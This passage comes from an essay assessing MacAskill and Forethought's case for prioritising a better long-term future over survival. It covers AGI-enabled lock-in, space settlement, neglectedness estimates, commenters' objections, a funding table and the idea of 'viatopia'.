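Forethought describes two ways effects could last. One depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work. Rulers could instruct AGI systems to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, these systems could keep exact copies of themselves in many places and check that their goals hadn't changed. The other is space settlement. Stars are so far apart that a small group might be able to defend one against a much stronger attacker. If so, whoever settled a star first could keep it, and the values they brought, indefinitely.

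Temporary events could become permanent through either route. A dictator who could hold power for only ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to secure the rest. Forethought thinks that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. No one has tried either route, so this is a judgement about technology that doesn't exist yet, as is a sceptic's certainty that nothing will last.

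### Can anyone improve it?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that work on F may be hard to do successfully. Forethought very roughly guesses that a mediocre future is about 100 times as large a problem as not surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Multiplying these guesses would make work on F 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two have similar priority, so he evidently doesn't trust the guesses much.

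MacAskill may be right that F is more neglected than survival. People don't want to die, so a frightening accident could quickly bring in large sums for work on survival, whereas hardly anyone worries about subtle moral mistakes in a thousand years' time. One commenter doubted that fear of death reliably leads people to fund survival, given that many spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing. Another pointed out that a company may build dangerous AI because its rivals will build it anyway. Both objections are reasons to think that survival will stay more neglected than MacAskill expects, but not that F will get more attention.

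It is less clear that work on F would succeed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that some events this century could have lasting effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will be good. A space treaty signed today might prevent later generations from writing a better one with the help of advanced AI. Immortal people might cling to their mistakes or have time to learn from them. The essay still says that MacAskill's proposals can be expected to do some good on average if lock-in happens this century.

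Readers of the launch post disagreed about whether survival or a better future is the safer aim. One argued that survival could turn out badly, for instance if people created vast numbers of suffering digital minds, while a better future is good by definition. Another replied that this certainty disappears in practice. Giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but it might also take power away from humans almost immediately. It is often easier to be confident about preventing extinction than about any particular plan for improving the future. MacAskill agreed with the first reader's main point and acknowledged the second's as a counterargument. The counterargument is a good one, because a project that aims at a better future may not achieve it.

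MacAskill and Trammell rely partly on Trammell's earlier argument that the worlds we save from catastrophe may be worse than average. A commenter answered that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also produced much of human progress, so the rescued worlds might be unusually good. MacAskill replied that past benefits may not continue. For example, competition rewards societies that develop science and industry, but this advantage would disappear once everyone had the same advanced technology.

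MacAskill also noticed an uncomfortable implication of treating value as a product. If all the factors have to go well together, it may be better for one decision-maker to control them, since independent decisions would nearly always include some mistakes. On the assumptions in the earlier table, making five factors rise and fall together increases the average value from 0.03 to 0.17. He says he feels torn, because he strongly favours liberal and decentralised societies. Given what twentieth-century dictators did with this kind of reasoning, it needs much better evidence than a toy model. The model also leaves out outcomes with negative value, which are the main danger of a single ruler.

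Another commenter objected that surviving this century isn't enough, because a civilisation that stays at risk will die out eventually. MacAskill answered that later risks reduce the value of improving S and F by the same proportion. Suppose there is only a 30% chance of surviving all later centuries. A two-point gain from safety then becomes 0.6 points, and a 72-point gain from perfecting the future becomes 21.6, so the ratio is still 36. His answer is correct if nobody can affect the later risks, but if we can, reducing them may be the best work of all. MacAskill thinks such work would look more like improving F, because it would involve making people wiser and institutions more competent.

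Time may also be short. Forethought admits that new fields take years to develop and that work on F looks better if AGI is at least three years away. It finds the history of AI safety encouraging, because the field once looked hopeless and now has dozens of organisations. But AI safety is a field that grew, and fields that didn't grow are less well known.

### What each side would fund

Much of the work would help with both S and F:

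| Mainly survival | Both | Mainly a better future |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and monitoring for engineered pandemics | Preventing anyone from using AI to seize permanent power | Rules for owning and settling space |
| Research on keeping AI under human control | Slowing the most rapid stage of AI progress | Research on which digital beings can suffer and what rights they should have |
| Refuges | Preventing wars that would leave survivors under worse governments | AI tools that help people reason and reach agreements |
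| | Deciding what values to give AI systems | Expiry dates for major laws and treaties |

The values of AI systems belong in the middle column because they would matter whether or not humans stay in control. Well-designed systems could help people avoid bad lock-in if they keep control, and an AI that cared about others might still create a fairly good future if they lose it. Forethought suggests starting with small versions of such problems. For example, countries will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for who owns the stars.

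MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, so he doesn't want anyone to choose an ideal society now. He would aim instead for "viatopia", his term for a condition from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could all thrive, and many futures would remain possible. This is why some of the work in the last column involves keeping decisions temporary. For example, a thirty-year ban on claiming other solar systems would give people time to think about how to divide them, without binding later generations.

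Ines would spend most of her money on the first two columns, and would pay for rules about distant stars only if living people cared about them. Ruth would do much the same but put more into refuges. Tom would fund all three columns. If he accepted MacAskill's figures of 80% for S and 10% for F, he should move money towards a better future until an extra dollar spent on survival raised S by eight times as many percentage points as that dollar could raise F.
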